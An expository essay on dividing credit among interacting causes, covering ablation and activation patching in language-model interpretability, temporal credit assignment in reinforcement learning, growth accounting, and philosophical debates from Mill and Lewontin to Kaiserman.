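# Assigning credit among complementary causes in interpretability, reinforcement learning and economics

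## Why an effect with several causes is hard to divide

Credit assignment is the problem of saying how much of an effect each of its causes produced. Researchers who study neural networks ask which words in a prompt led a language model to its answer. Designers of game-playing programs ask which moves led to a win. Economists ask how much of a year's growth came from machines. The answer is usually an attribution, a number that says how much of the effect one cause produced. When each cause adds a separate amount to the effect, those numbers only need to be measured. But many causes interact. Some work only in combination, and others can substitute for each other, so that removing one changes nothing.

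Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a case of the first sort in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight language model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They had found one group of signals inside the model connected with Dallas and another connected with naming a capital, and they suppressed each group in turn. The model named the capitals of other states when the Dallas signals were suppressed, and gave words that were not capitals when the capital signals were. Since removing either group was enough to lose the correct answer, measuring each group's credit by the effect of removing it gives both groups full credit for "Austin", and the same answer is counted twice.

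*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs two advertisements, one with the American football player Colin Kaepernick and one with the tennis player Serena Williams, and wants to know how much each contributed to sales. If there were only one ad, its contribution would be sales with the ad minus sales without it. With two, the company could know exactly what every customer would have bought after seeing neither ad, only one of them, or both, and still have several defensible ways to split the total. More data would not settle the choice, because economists have not agreed on which quantity to measure.

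### Baselines, coalitions and interactions

An effect can only be defined relative to a baseline, an alternative state to compare with the actual one. For an advertisement, the baseline is not showing the ad, but for the inputs of a neural network there are many candidates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists an input of all zeros, the average input, a random example from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy.

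Once a baseline is fixed, the coalition value v(S) is the outcome when the causes in the set S take their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. The term "coalition" comes from game theory, where S is a group of players who cooperate. Two causes give four coalition values: v(neither), v(first), v(second) and v(both). The whole effect to be divided is v(both) minus v(neither).

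The interaction measures how far the two causes are from simply adding:

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

The interaction between two causes is zero when each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. Causes with a positive interaction are complementary, meaning that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Causes with a negative interaction are redundant, since each can to some extent substitute for the other.

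Most people who ask for shares also expect them to sum to the whole effect. This adding-up condition is called efficiency or completeness in the literature. It rules out the double credit in the Dallas case, but it is a weak requirement. Weitze's example is "last-touch" attribution, a common marketing rule that gives the entire effect to the last ad a customer saw. Its shares always add up, but they can give full credit to an ad that influenced nobody if customers happened to see it last.

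### Three elementary patterns

The simplest cases have two causes and an outcome that runs from 0 to 1. Each cause is either at its baseline (0) or at its actual value (1).

| First cause | Second cause | AND: both needed | OR: either suffices | Additive: half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole effect is 1 in every column. The two obvious ways to test a single cause give very different results. One is to add the cause to the baseline and measure the gain in the outcome. The other is to start with both causes, remove one and measure the loss.

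| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from adding one cause alone | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Loss from removing one cause | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the AND case, neither cause produces any of the effect alone, but removing either one eliminates the effect. In the OR case, either cause produces the full effect alone, so removing just one changes nothing. The two tests agree only in the additive case, which is also the only case where the results for the two causes sum to 1.

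The two causes are exactly alike in every column, so giving each half the credit is reasonable as a matter of fairness. But this split is the same in all three columns, so someone who knows only that each cause "contributed one half" can't tell whether removing one would eliminate all, none or half of the effect.

All three patterns have counterparts in real models. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a program that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word doesn't change the program's answer, so every word looks unimportant on that test, although replacing all of them would reverse the answer. For the AND pattern, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats some groups of words in a prompt as units whose contribution disappears when any one word is masked. For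 a pair of words, that contribution is the interaction given above.

One can sort a model's answers by which inputs they depend on, without assigning any numbers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, shows the model each of two inputs alone and then both together. If only one input alone produces the same answer as the two together, that input was decisive. If each does, either was sufficient, and if neither does, the model needed both.

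### Five times six

Real causes are seldom all-or-nothing, and multiplication makes a better working example than a switch. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, x and y. At the baseline both equal 1. Then x rises to 5 and y to 6, and the output goes from 1 to 30, a change of 29. (The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill used five and six to argue that such questions are empty.)

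| | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither raised | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x raised | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Only y raised | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both raised | 5 | 6 | 30 |

Raising x alone adds 4, and raising y alone adds 5. These gains sum to 9, which is 20 short of the total change of 29, because neither includes the interaction between x and y (30 − 5 − 6 + 1 = 20). If both inputs start out raised, putting x back to 1 takes the output from 30 to 6, a loss of 24, and putting y back takes it from 30 to 5, a loss of 25. These losses sum to 49, which is 20 too many, because each loss includes all of the interaction.

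Picture the output as the area of a rectangle that starts at one unit by one. Making it 5 wide adds a strip of area 4 along one side, and making it 6 tall adds a strip of area 5 along another. The other 20 units of added area are in the corner, a piece four units by five that exists only because the rectangle grew in both directions. Everyone agrees on how to credit the strips, so the dispute is over how to credit the corner.

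One way to make the shares add up is to undo the changes in sequence, crediting each input with the drop that occurs at its turn. If x is restored first, it gets 24 and y gets the remaining 5. If y is restored first, it gets 25 and x gets the remaining 4. Both sequences sum to 29, but x gets about 83 percent of the change in the first and about 14 percent in the second. Weitze argues that every sequence of this kind is legitimate, as is any compromise between them. On this view, each cause must receive what it produces alone, but the joint part can go to either or be split in any proportion, so the credit due to x is anything from 4 to 24.

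### What each field wants credit for

Researchers assign credit in neural networks to understand how a model works. They can assign it to the model's inputs, such as the pixels of a picture or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a text, or to its components, the parts that do the calculating. The main components of most language models are layers of neurons, which process the information at each token's position, and layers of attention heads, which move information between positions. An attribution is a claim about how much of the model's output an input or component accounts for, compared with some baseline. The component can be a single neuron, a head or a whole layer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, add attributions to individual training examples and point out that largely the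 same techniques work for all three. They also note that the most direct technique, changing one item at a time, misses effects that several items produce jointly.

That weakness matters most in the search for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Researchers find circuits mainly by ablation, replacing a component's value with a baseline value and watching the output. A related technique, activation patching, copies an internal value from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers two components that feed a third. If the connection is an AND, spoiling either component in a good run damages the output, but repairing only one in a bad run does nothing. If it is an OR, spoiling only one in a good run does nothing, but repairing either one in a bad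 run restores the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) breaks circuits down into AND, OR and additive connections. Because most methods of finding circuits rely on spoiling good runs, as the paper observes, they will tend to overlook backups.

Backups do occur in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. A few of its attention heads supply the right name at the end of a sentence mentioning two people, and others take over when those fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much removing these heads lowers the model's margin in favor of the right name, which is 2.57 when the model is intact. Ablating the three main heads together lowers the margin by only 0.28. Ablating each of the eleven main and backup heads separately produces losses that add up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven at once lowers the margin by 1.30.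 The sum of the single removals is therefore about half the group's effect, whereas for a random set of heads of the same size the two figures roughly agree.

Reinforcement learning assigns credit in order to improve behaviour. A program called the agent takes a series of actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The rewards may come late. In the chess example in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing before the game ends, so it would be a mistake to credit only the final move. The agent has to learn which of its moves to repeat. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as using limited experience to learn an action's influence on an outcome, including telling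 good decisions from good luck. The survey finds broad agreement on this informal idea but very little on how to define credit mathematically.

Economists use growth accounting to divide past growth into parts credited to capital, labour and a remainder called productivity. In *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American private business outside farming rose 2.2 percent in 2025. It credits 0.9 percentage points to more capital per hour worked, 0.4 to changes in the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to the remainder (the parts add up only approximately). If new machines are worth more in the hands of better-educated workers, some of that growth depends on both together, and the three figures do not show how it was credited. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) similarly warn that statistics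 may misattribute the gains from AI between capital and productivity.

Some economic attributions don't have this problem. The same three Federal Reserve economists estimated that spending on AI added about 0.73 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). The estimate was hard to make because no official category covers AI and much of the equipment is imported. But total spending is by definition the sum of different kinds of spending, so there is no interaction to divide among them.

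### The competing answers

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the main answers to the problem differ in which assumptions they accept. Mill's answer, the most sceptical, is that a joint effect cannot be divided among its causes. Researchers who rely on ablation usually credit a cause with whatever the outcome loses without it. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is meant as a fair share and averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. In growth accounting and in integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, each cause gets credit for the effect of its own change along the path from the baseline to the actual state. MacLeod and colleagues prefer to measure the interaction and report it separately. In reinforcement learning, credit is whatever helps the agent decide better next time.

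## The view that a joint effect cannot be divided

Mill's remark about five and six comes from an argument about farming. Some eighteenth-century economists, including Adam Smith, thought that nature helps farmers more than manufacturers. Mill replied in *The Principles of Political Economy* that nobody can make this comparison. He held that when an effect requires both of two conditions, it is "unmeaning" to credit so much of it to one and so much to the other. He compared this to asking which blade of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. A job may need very little labour, but if it cannot be done without that labour, the product depends on labour as completely as on nature.

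Mill argued that land earns rent because its supply is limited. His opponents had taken the rent as evidence that land provides a greater service, since farmers pay for land while manufacturers pay nothing for the natural forces they use. Mill replied that if air were scarce and people could own it, its owners would charge for it too, although the air would do the same work as before. A price therefore reflects scarcity and doesn't measure how much of the product a factor made. Prices are still a tempting way to assign shares, because payments to landowners, workers and owners of machines add up to a total. The economist Richard Nelson later raised a related objection to growth accounting.

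Mill's argument depends largely on the words "cannot occur without". In the rectangle example, both inputs started at 1, and only the corner was in dispute. Mill compares the product with nothing. If both factors start at 0, raising either one alone leaves the product at 0, so the interaction is the entire 30. His argument is strongest in that case and weaker when each cause has some effect by itself.

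### Bricks, mortar and the analysis of variance

The geneticist Lewontin made the same case about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). When two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar is an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment. When causes interact, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign amounts to the causes of an individual event.

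Geneticists had what looked like a way round this. Instead of dividing one person's height, they divided the differences in height across a population, using a statistical technique called analysis of variance. It starts by writing each individual's distance from the population average as a sum:

distance from average = genotype effect + environment effect + interaction + remainder

The genotype effect is the average height of people with the same genes, minus the population average. The environment effect is the same difference for people who share an environment. The interaction is the average height of people who share both, minus the population average and the two effects, so here it is measured from population averages rather than a single baseline. The remainder covers accidents and measurement error. The variance is the average squared distance from the population average, and it splits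 into parts that match these four terms. Heritability is the genetic part as a fraction of the total variance.

Lewontin objected that every term in this sum is an average over one particular population, so the answer changes with that population's mix of genes and environments. A biologist needs the norm of reaction, a table of how each genotype develops in each environment. Here is an invented one for the heights, in centimetres, of a plant with two equally common genotypes.

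| | Cool (20% of plants) | Mild (60%) | Warm (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First genotype | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second genotype | 70 | 50 | 30 |

The average height is 50 and the variance is 80. Both genotypes average 50, so analysis of variance attributes none of the variation to genes, half to the environment and half to the interaction. If someone sows the same seeds only in warm places, every difference in height is a difference between genotypes, and the genetic share rises to 100 percent, although both genotypes respond to temperature exactly as before.

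The same table shows that the environmental share does not measure how much variation would disappear if everyone had the same environment. Growing all the plants in the warm raises the variance from 80 to 100, because the two genotypes differ more there than they usually do. Growing them all in mild conditions would reduce the variance to zero. Sowing only the second genotype, the one that responds to temperature, removes all genetic differences but doubles the variance to 160. The original shares are not enough to predict any of these results.

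Crossing patterns like this one occur in nature. Lewontin plotted how well fruit-fly larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures, using data from Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky. Most genotypes did better at some temperatures than at others, and many of the lines crossed. Researchers can't draw such a plot for complex human traits because they can't raise the same genotype in a range of environments.

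Lewontin's practical worry was that people would mistakenly believe a highly heritable trait is hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still respond completely to a simple change in the environment. Otherwise, he pointed out, doctors could never treat inherited disorders of metabolism. High heritability also doesn't show that the genes act through biology alone. If employers discriminate by skin colour, genes that affect skin colour also affect income, so economic success would appear heritable in the analysis.

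Lewontin allowed one exception, which is when genetic and environmental effects simply add, so that genotypes differ by the same amount in every environment. In that case, the population's mix of genotypes and environments doesn't matter, and analysis of variance can reveal how the causes work. He thought people assumed additivity far too readily. A population that lives in a narrow range of environments will usually show less interaction than exists over the full range, so a small measured interaction, which is a common defence of the assumption, doesn't establish that the effects add.

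### The need for a common currency

The philosopher Sober argued in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) that additivity is the wrong thing to look for. He began by distinguishing how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made.

When gravity and electricity both accelerate a particle, Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. Neither calculation depends on the other force, and the two results add. The gravitational force is both what gravity contributed and the difference gravity made, because removing gravity would remove exactly that force. We can work this out without comparing the particle with any others.

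There is no answer to how much Jane's genes and her environment each contributed to her height. No law gives the number of inches her genes would have produced with no environment, so there are no separate amounts to add up. We can still ask which of the two makes more difference, but that requires comparing Jane with people who have other genes and other environments, and the answer depends on which people we choose.

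Sober showed this dependence with a table of corn plant heights. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) adapts the example to three plant strains and three fertilisers.

| | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

If every combination of strain and fertiliser has the same number of plants, fertiliser matters far more than strain. Changing the fertiliser changes the height by up to 60 cm, while changing the strain changes it by at most 10 cm, and fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variance. Suppose that in a second field, 99 percent of the plants of each strain get FastGro and the rest are split evenly between the other two fertilisers. The variance due to fertiliser is then only 9, against about 17 for strain, so strain matters more. Yet an Expensive plant treated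 with SuperGro is 145 cm tall in both fields and grew the same way in each. Which factor matters more in a field therefore can't be a fact about how this plant got its height.

The table is also perfectly additive, since an Expensive plant is 10 cm taller than a Cheap one whatever the fertiliser. So Lewontin's exception is narrower than he suggested. Additivity guarantees that the 10 cm gap is the same in every field, but it doesn't fix each factor's share of the variance. It also doesn't help to divide the 145 cm, because a seed with no environment has no height. Sober concluded that additivity is not sufficient for dividing an effect. A product can also be turned into a sum by taking logarithms. The logarithm of 30 is the logarithm of 5 plus the logarithm of 6, which gives 5 about 47 percent of the credit and 6 about 53 percent, but this division results only from the change of scale.

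Dividing an effect doesn't require additivity either. Sober imagined that bodies consisted of "height particles", some supplied by genes and some by the environment. We could then divide Jane's height between the two by counting particles. The count would still work if a good diet made her genes supply particles faster, although the two effects would no longer add. Similarly, we can count the bricks that each of two men lays even if they keep getting in each other's way. Each cause must supply its own amount of the same kind of thing. But the count only shows that the genes supplied the extra particles, and someone could reasonably reply that the diet deserves the credit for them.

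### Attempts to rescue degrees

Northcott doesn't accept that biology and physics need different notions of causal importance. He defines a cause's efficacy as the effect with the cause present minus the effect with the cause at some baseline level, keeping background conditions as constant as possible. If the baseline is total absence, genes and environment each have an efficacy of 145 cm for the 145 cm plant. Northcott sees no paradox in this because the efficacy of the two together is also 145 cm, so no calculation credits anything with more than the whole effect. Comparing the plant with the available alternatives gives more useful numbers. SuperGro made a difference of 45 cm relative to the average of the other two fertilisers, and Expensive seed made a difference of 7.5 cm relative to the average of the other two strains.

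He illustrates the use of this with a farmer who gets a yield of 4 per plant and can afford one improvement. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would cut it to 2. The farmer should buy the new strain. Analysis of variance points to the greenhouse instead, because it includes the combination of both improvements, which the farmer will never try. With that combination included, both strains average 5, while the averages for the two greenhouses differ.

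Northcott shows that a good deal can still be said about joint causes, even for a single plant, where analysis of variance cannot help. But his numbers measure the difference each cause makes, not its share of the effect. If two causes each make a difference of 145 cm, those figures are not shares of a 145 cm total. Mill could have accepted every number in the calculation and still held that the joint effect cannot be divided.

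Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, goes further and assigns shares. He agrees with the sceptics that causing is all-or-nothing, but he thinks a cause contributes more the closer it came to being enough by itself. He compares this to two people surrounding a tree with linked arms. It makes no sense to say that one of them surrounded it more than the other, but the one with longer arms may have contributed more to the surrounding.

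Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, apply this to a car crash that required both a drunk driver and a rainstorm:

driver's share = P(crash given drunkenness) ÷ [P(crash given drunkenness) + P(crash given rainstorm)]

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the drunkenness contributed 82 percent and the storm 18 percent. The method also works for redundant causes. In Kaiserman's example, a committee of four votes unanimously to keep faulty equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the others have one each, so no one member's vote changed the outcome. Kaiserman treats each smallest group that could have carried the motion as a separate causing of the injury. If every member was equally likely to vote either way, the chair's share is 58 percent in each group of the chair and one colleague, and the other three members have a third each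 in the group without the chair.

These shares always sum to 1 within a group, because the formula divides by their total, but a cause's share can depend on how common the other causes are. Suppose two independent causes are both necessary and together sufficient. The probability of the effect given the first cause is then the probability of the second, so the first cause's share rises as the second becomes more common. Imagine a circuit in which two components must both be active to produce an answer, with the first active on 10 percent of texts and the second on 50 percent. If those frequencies supply the probabilities, the first component gets 83 percent of the credit. On a collection of texts with the frequencies reversed, it gets 17 percent for the same answer to the same prompt. This is Lewontin's problem with populations again. Kaiserman accepts that shares depend on what one holds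 fixed, and Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that the same act in a war could make a large contribution in some circumstances and a small one in others.

Ordinary judgments follow a similar pattern. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, review experiments in which people win a prize only if they roll a six and also toss heads. People give more causal credit to the six, the less likely event, and Kaiserman's formula gives it 75 percent. When either event alone is enough to win, people favour the more likely one. The consistency of these judgments across many studies is good evidence that people think of causes in degrees, but weaker evidence that the degrees describe how the prize came about, since the rules treat the die and the coin exactly alike.

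Beebee has since joined the critics. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) imagine one author who had the idea for a paper, another who put in most of the hours and a third who wrote most of the words. They argue that we can't ask who contributed more without saying more of what. They accept that one factory can cause more pollution than another, because pollution comes in amounts, but they deny that this makes the factory "more of a cause". They also argue that no acceptable method could combine the various measures into one overall ranking of causes, citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can turn voters' rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. But Arrow's theorem concerns only rankings, and measures that share a common scale can be added with weights. The argument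 therefore works only if the different measures of contribution have no common scale, which is very plausible for ideas, hours and words.

Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no unique way to measure them. An episode of low blood sugar in someone with diabetes may have dozens of causes, and it helps to know which of them did most to make it more likely, earlier or more severe. This is a good reason to keep using several measures, but it does not answer Mill's objection to a single division.

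### Whether a neural network has a common currency

Most language models contain something close to height particles. Each attention head and each layer of neurons adds a list of numbers to a running total at every token's position. After the last layer, the model rescales this total and converts it into logits, the scores for each possible next token. The conversion is linear, so once the rescaling factor is fixed, the logit for "Austin" is exactly the sum of one term from each component and one from the original input. Researchers can read these terms off a single run of the model without comparing it with a population of other prompts. In that respect, the terms resemble the forces on a particle more than the causes of Jane's height.

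The resemblance is only partial, even at this last step. The rescaling factor depends on the size of the total, so changing one component's output alters the terms of all the others. The model then turns logits into probabilities, which is not a linear step. Suppose two possible answers have equal logits, and two components each add 2 to the logit of the right one. The first addition raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent, and the second raises it only to 98. Whether the two components simply add therefore depends on which outcome the researcher chose to explain. They have no interaction when the outcome is measured in logits, but in probabilities they are redundant, with an interaction of about −0.28.

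A larger difficulty is that components also affect each other. For Newton's particle, removing gravity would take away exactly what it contributed. In a network, the two amounts can differ greatly. When the main heads of GPT-2 small are removed, its backup heads add more, so the total falls by less than the main heads had been adding. The terms of the original run still sum correctly, but they don't predict what happens without the main heads.

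The sum also covers only what each component adds directly, not what caused it to add that much. To produce its output, an attention head multiplies the information it copies from an earlier token by how strongly it attends to that token. Often one set of earlier signals controls the attention and another supplies the information. The head's term in the logit may be well defined, but dividing it between those two sets of signals means dividing a product between its factors, as in Mill's example of five times six.

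## The view that a cause is worth what is lost without it

Even if nobody can divide a joint effect, we can still ask what would have happened without one of its causes. The philosopher David Hume described causes this way in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". David Lewis gave the idea a formal statement in 1973. On Lewis's account, one event depends causally on another if it would occur with the other and would not occur without it. Lawyers know this as the but-for test. Measured as an amount instead of a yes or no, it becomes a rule for credit:

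credit for a cause = v(all causes) − v(all causes but this one)

The rule makes no attempt to produce shares, so Mill's objection doesn't touch it.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, says that interpretability researchers mostly take this view for granted, and argues that it suits them better than it suits many other scientists. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and many rival theories of causation try to do without such comparisons. In interpretability, by contrast, an ablation is a real experiment on the model, because a researcher can run the network twice on the same input, change one internal value the second time and compare the outputs. One rival theory holds that a cause passes on some conserved quantity, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another, but Mueller leaves open what that quantity would be in a language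 model.

### Breaking an answer and restoring it

The usual form of the experiment is activation patching. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which components deal with the landmark. A second prompt, "The Louvre is in", changes the landmark and keeps everything else the same. The procedure is:

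1. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite the value of one component with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved, for instance by comparing the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Researchers call the prompt with the behaviour they want to explain "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Copying can go either way. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run, to see whether the answer breaks. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run, to see whether the answer comes back. With two causes, the credit each method gives the first is:

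noising credit = v(both) − v(second)

denoising credit = v(first) − v(neither)

The difference between the two is the interaction. For five times six, it is the disputed corner of the rectangle.

Chen and colleagues built the AND, OR and additive patterns into a tiny network in which two attention heads each send a signal to a unit that sums them. Both signals are 1, except in the additive version, where the second is 1.5. In the AND version, the unit subtracts 1 from the sum and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. In the OR version, it outputs the sum, capped at 1. In the additive version, it outputs the sum. The corrupted value of each signal is 0.

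| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Clean run, first signal corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Clean run, second signal corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising credit (first, second) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, first signal restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, second signal restored | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Denoising credit (first, second) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 |

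Noising gives each AND input full credit and each OR input none, and denoising does the reverse.

In a network with several layers, denoising can also credit a component for work done by earlier ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising identifies both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head and both words were in place, so restoring that value is enough to restore the answer, even though the neuron could not have produced the answer alone.

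The choice of direction can matter a great deal in trained models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any component of a language model, noising credit equals denoising credit plus an interaction between the component and the signals that travel around it, which act as the second cause. They also ranked all the attention heads of several models both ways. For GPT-2 small, the two rankings are almost identical (correlation 0.996) when the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation falls to 0.51 when the task is to supply the correct one of two names and the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. On the same task, the correlation for GPT-2 medium is 0.15.

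Noising and denoising each miss some important heads. One head that supplies the right name adds 2.58 to the model's margin when restored in a corrupted run (denoising), more than any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowers the margin by only 0.29. Nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone gives the later heads almost no usable information.

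### Causes that removal misses

Mueller illustrates the general problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and it shatters. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the but-for test implies that neither throw caused the breakage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, they call it preemption. Suzy's throw clearly caused the breakage in that case, but it still fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

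The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a repair for preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates with a loan. Alice has bad credit, but the lender turns her down because she is a woman and never checks it. If she had been a man, the lender would have run the check and turned her down anyway, so changing only her gender does not change the decision. Halpern's test lets us hold part of the actual situation fixed while we change the candidate cause. If we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender counts as a cause. The equivalent in a neural network is to remove a main component while freezing its backup at the value it had in the intact model, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does with GPT-2 small. The test identifies causes, but the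 amount of credit still depends on what the researcher chooses to freeze.

The example of two rocks hitting a bottle at the same instant is contrived, but Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks. A layer contains many neurons that act simultaneously, and engineers can often delete a large part of a network with little loss of performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical reason to expect such redundancy. For some kinds of data, the usual training method spreads predictive power over several components, so if one is lost, the others can compensate.

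In 2024, Mueller knew of preemption in language models but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives stronger evidence of redundancy. It describes two subnetworks that both perform the two-name task with perfect accuracy, although only 4.1 percent of their combined parts belong to both. Each subnetwork is therefore sufficient for the task, but simultaneous overdetermination would also require both to be at work when the whole model runs, which this result doesn't establish.

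Mueller raises another difficulty, also from Hall, which is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. It can hold at every link of a chain and still fail between the first event and the last. In Hall's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Ducking also interacts with the boulder, because it saves the hiker's life only when the boulder is rolling.

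This affects how researchers draw circuits, because many methods keep a component only if removing it changes the model's final answer. Such methods can leave out components that explain how later ones get their inputs. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had traced how the model continues a numbered list, predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit included a layer 3 feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into it.

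Mueller ran the same method again to explain that feature's activity instead of the model's answer, and the missing chain appeared. Features in the earliest layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect runs of numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that detect increasing runs. A parallel chain detects the commas in lists of numbers. The search also returned features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts used in the test more than the way the model counts. Keeping every local link would therefore soon make a circuit unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some of these links and using more varied texts to filter out the incidental ones.

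Dependence does carry through a chain under some conditions. In one set that Halpern gives, the middle link lies on every path from the first link to the last, and the first link can put the middle one into any of its possible states. A single neuron in a large network rarely meets either requirement. The complete set of values that one layer passes to the next lies on every path, but it is too large and mixed for researchers to interpret easily.

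### Sorting connections into gates

Each direction misses some causes, so Mueller recommends using both, and Chen and colleagues turned this into a method for finding circuits. They work with connections between components, and treat each component as an AND, OR or additive gate for its incoming connections.

Existing methods differ in how they treat the two inputs of an OR gate. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the model's output, tests each incoming connection by patching, keeps those that matter and then moves back to the components they came from. At an OR gate, cutting the first connection tested changes nothing, so the search discards it. Cutting the second then breaks the gate, so the search keeps whichever connection it tests last. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the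 others intact, so they find neither connection.

Chen and colleagues show that the pattern in the tiny network holds generally. Noising can miss OR connections, denoising can miss AND connections, and neither misses additive ones. They also derive a result about the two standard tests of a circuit, faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output with the rest of the model ablated, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour.

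| Connections the smallest circuit must contain | AND gates | OR gates | Additive gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the best faithfulness | All | Any one per gate | All |
| For the best completeness | Any one per gate | All | All |

Cutting any one input turns off an AND gate, but an OR gate stays on as long as one input works. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful while leaving out every backup in the model.

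They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: supplying the right name, finishing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" over "herself" after "Many girls insulted". They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. On the name task, they then removed one or two connections of the same type from the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, and for additive connections it did much more. Removing a single OR connection did little, but this is weak evidence because a connection had to have little effect under noising to be labelled OR. Comparing one AND removal with two is a better test, since the labelling didn't guarantee the result.

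Combining both directions also produced more complete circuits. For circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, using both directions lowered the average disagreement by about 22 connections for the step-by-step search, 5 for the gradient method and 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep. They report only these reductions, not the original levels, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from OR gates.

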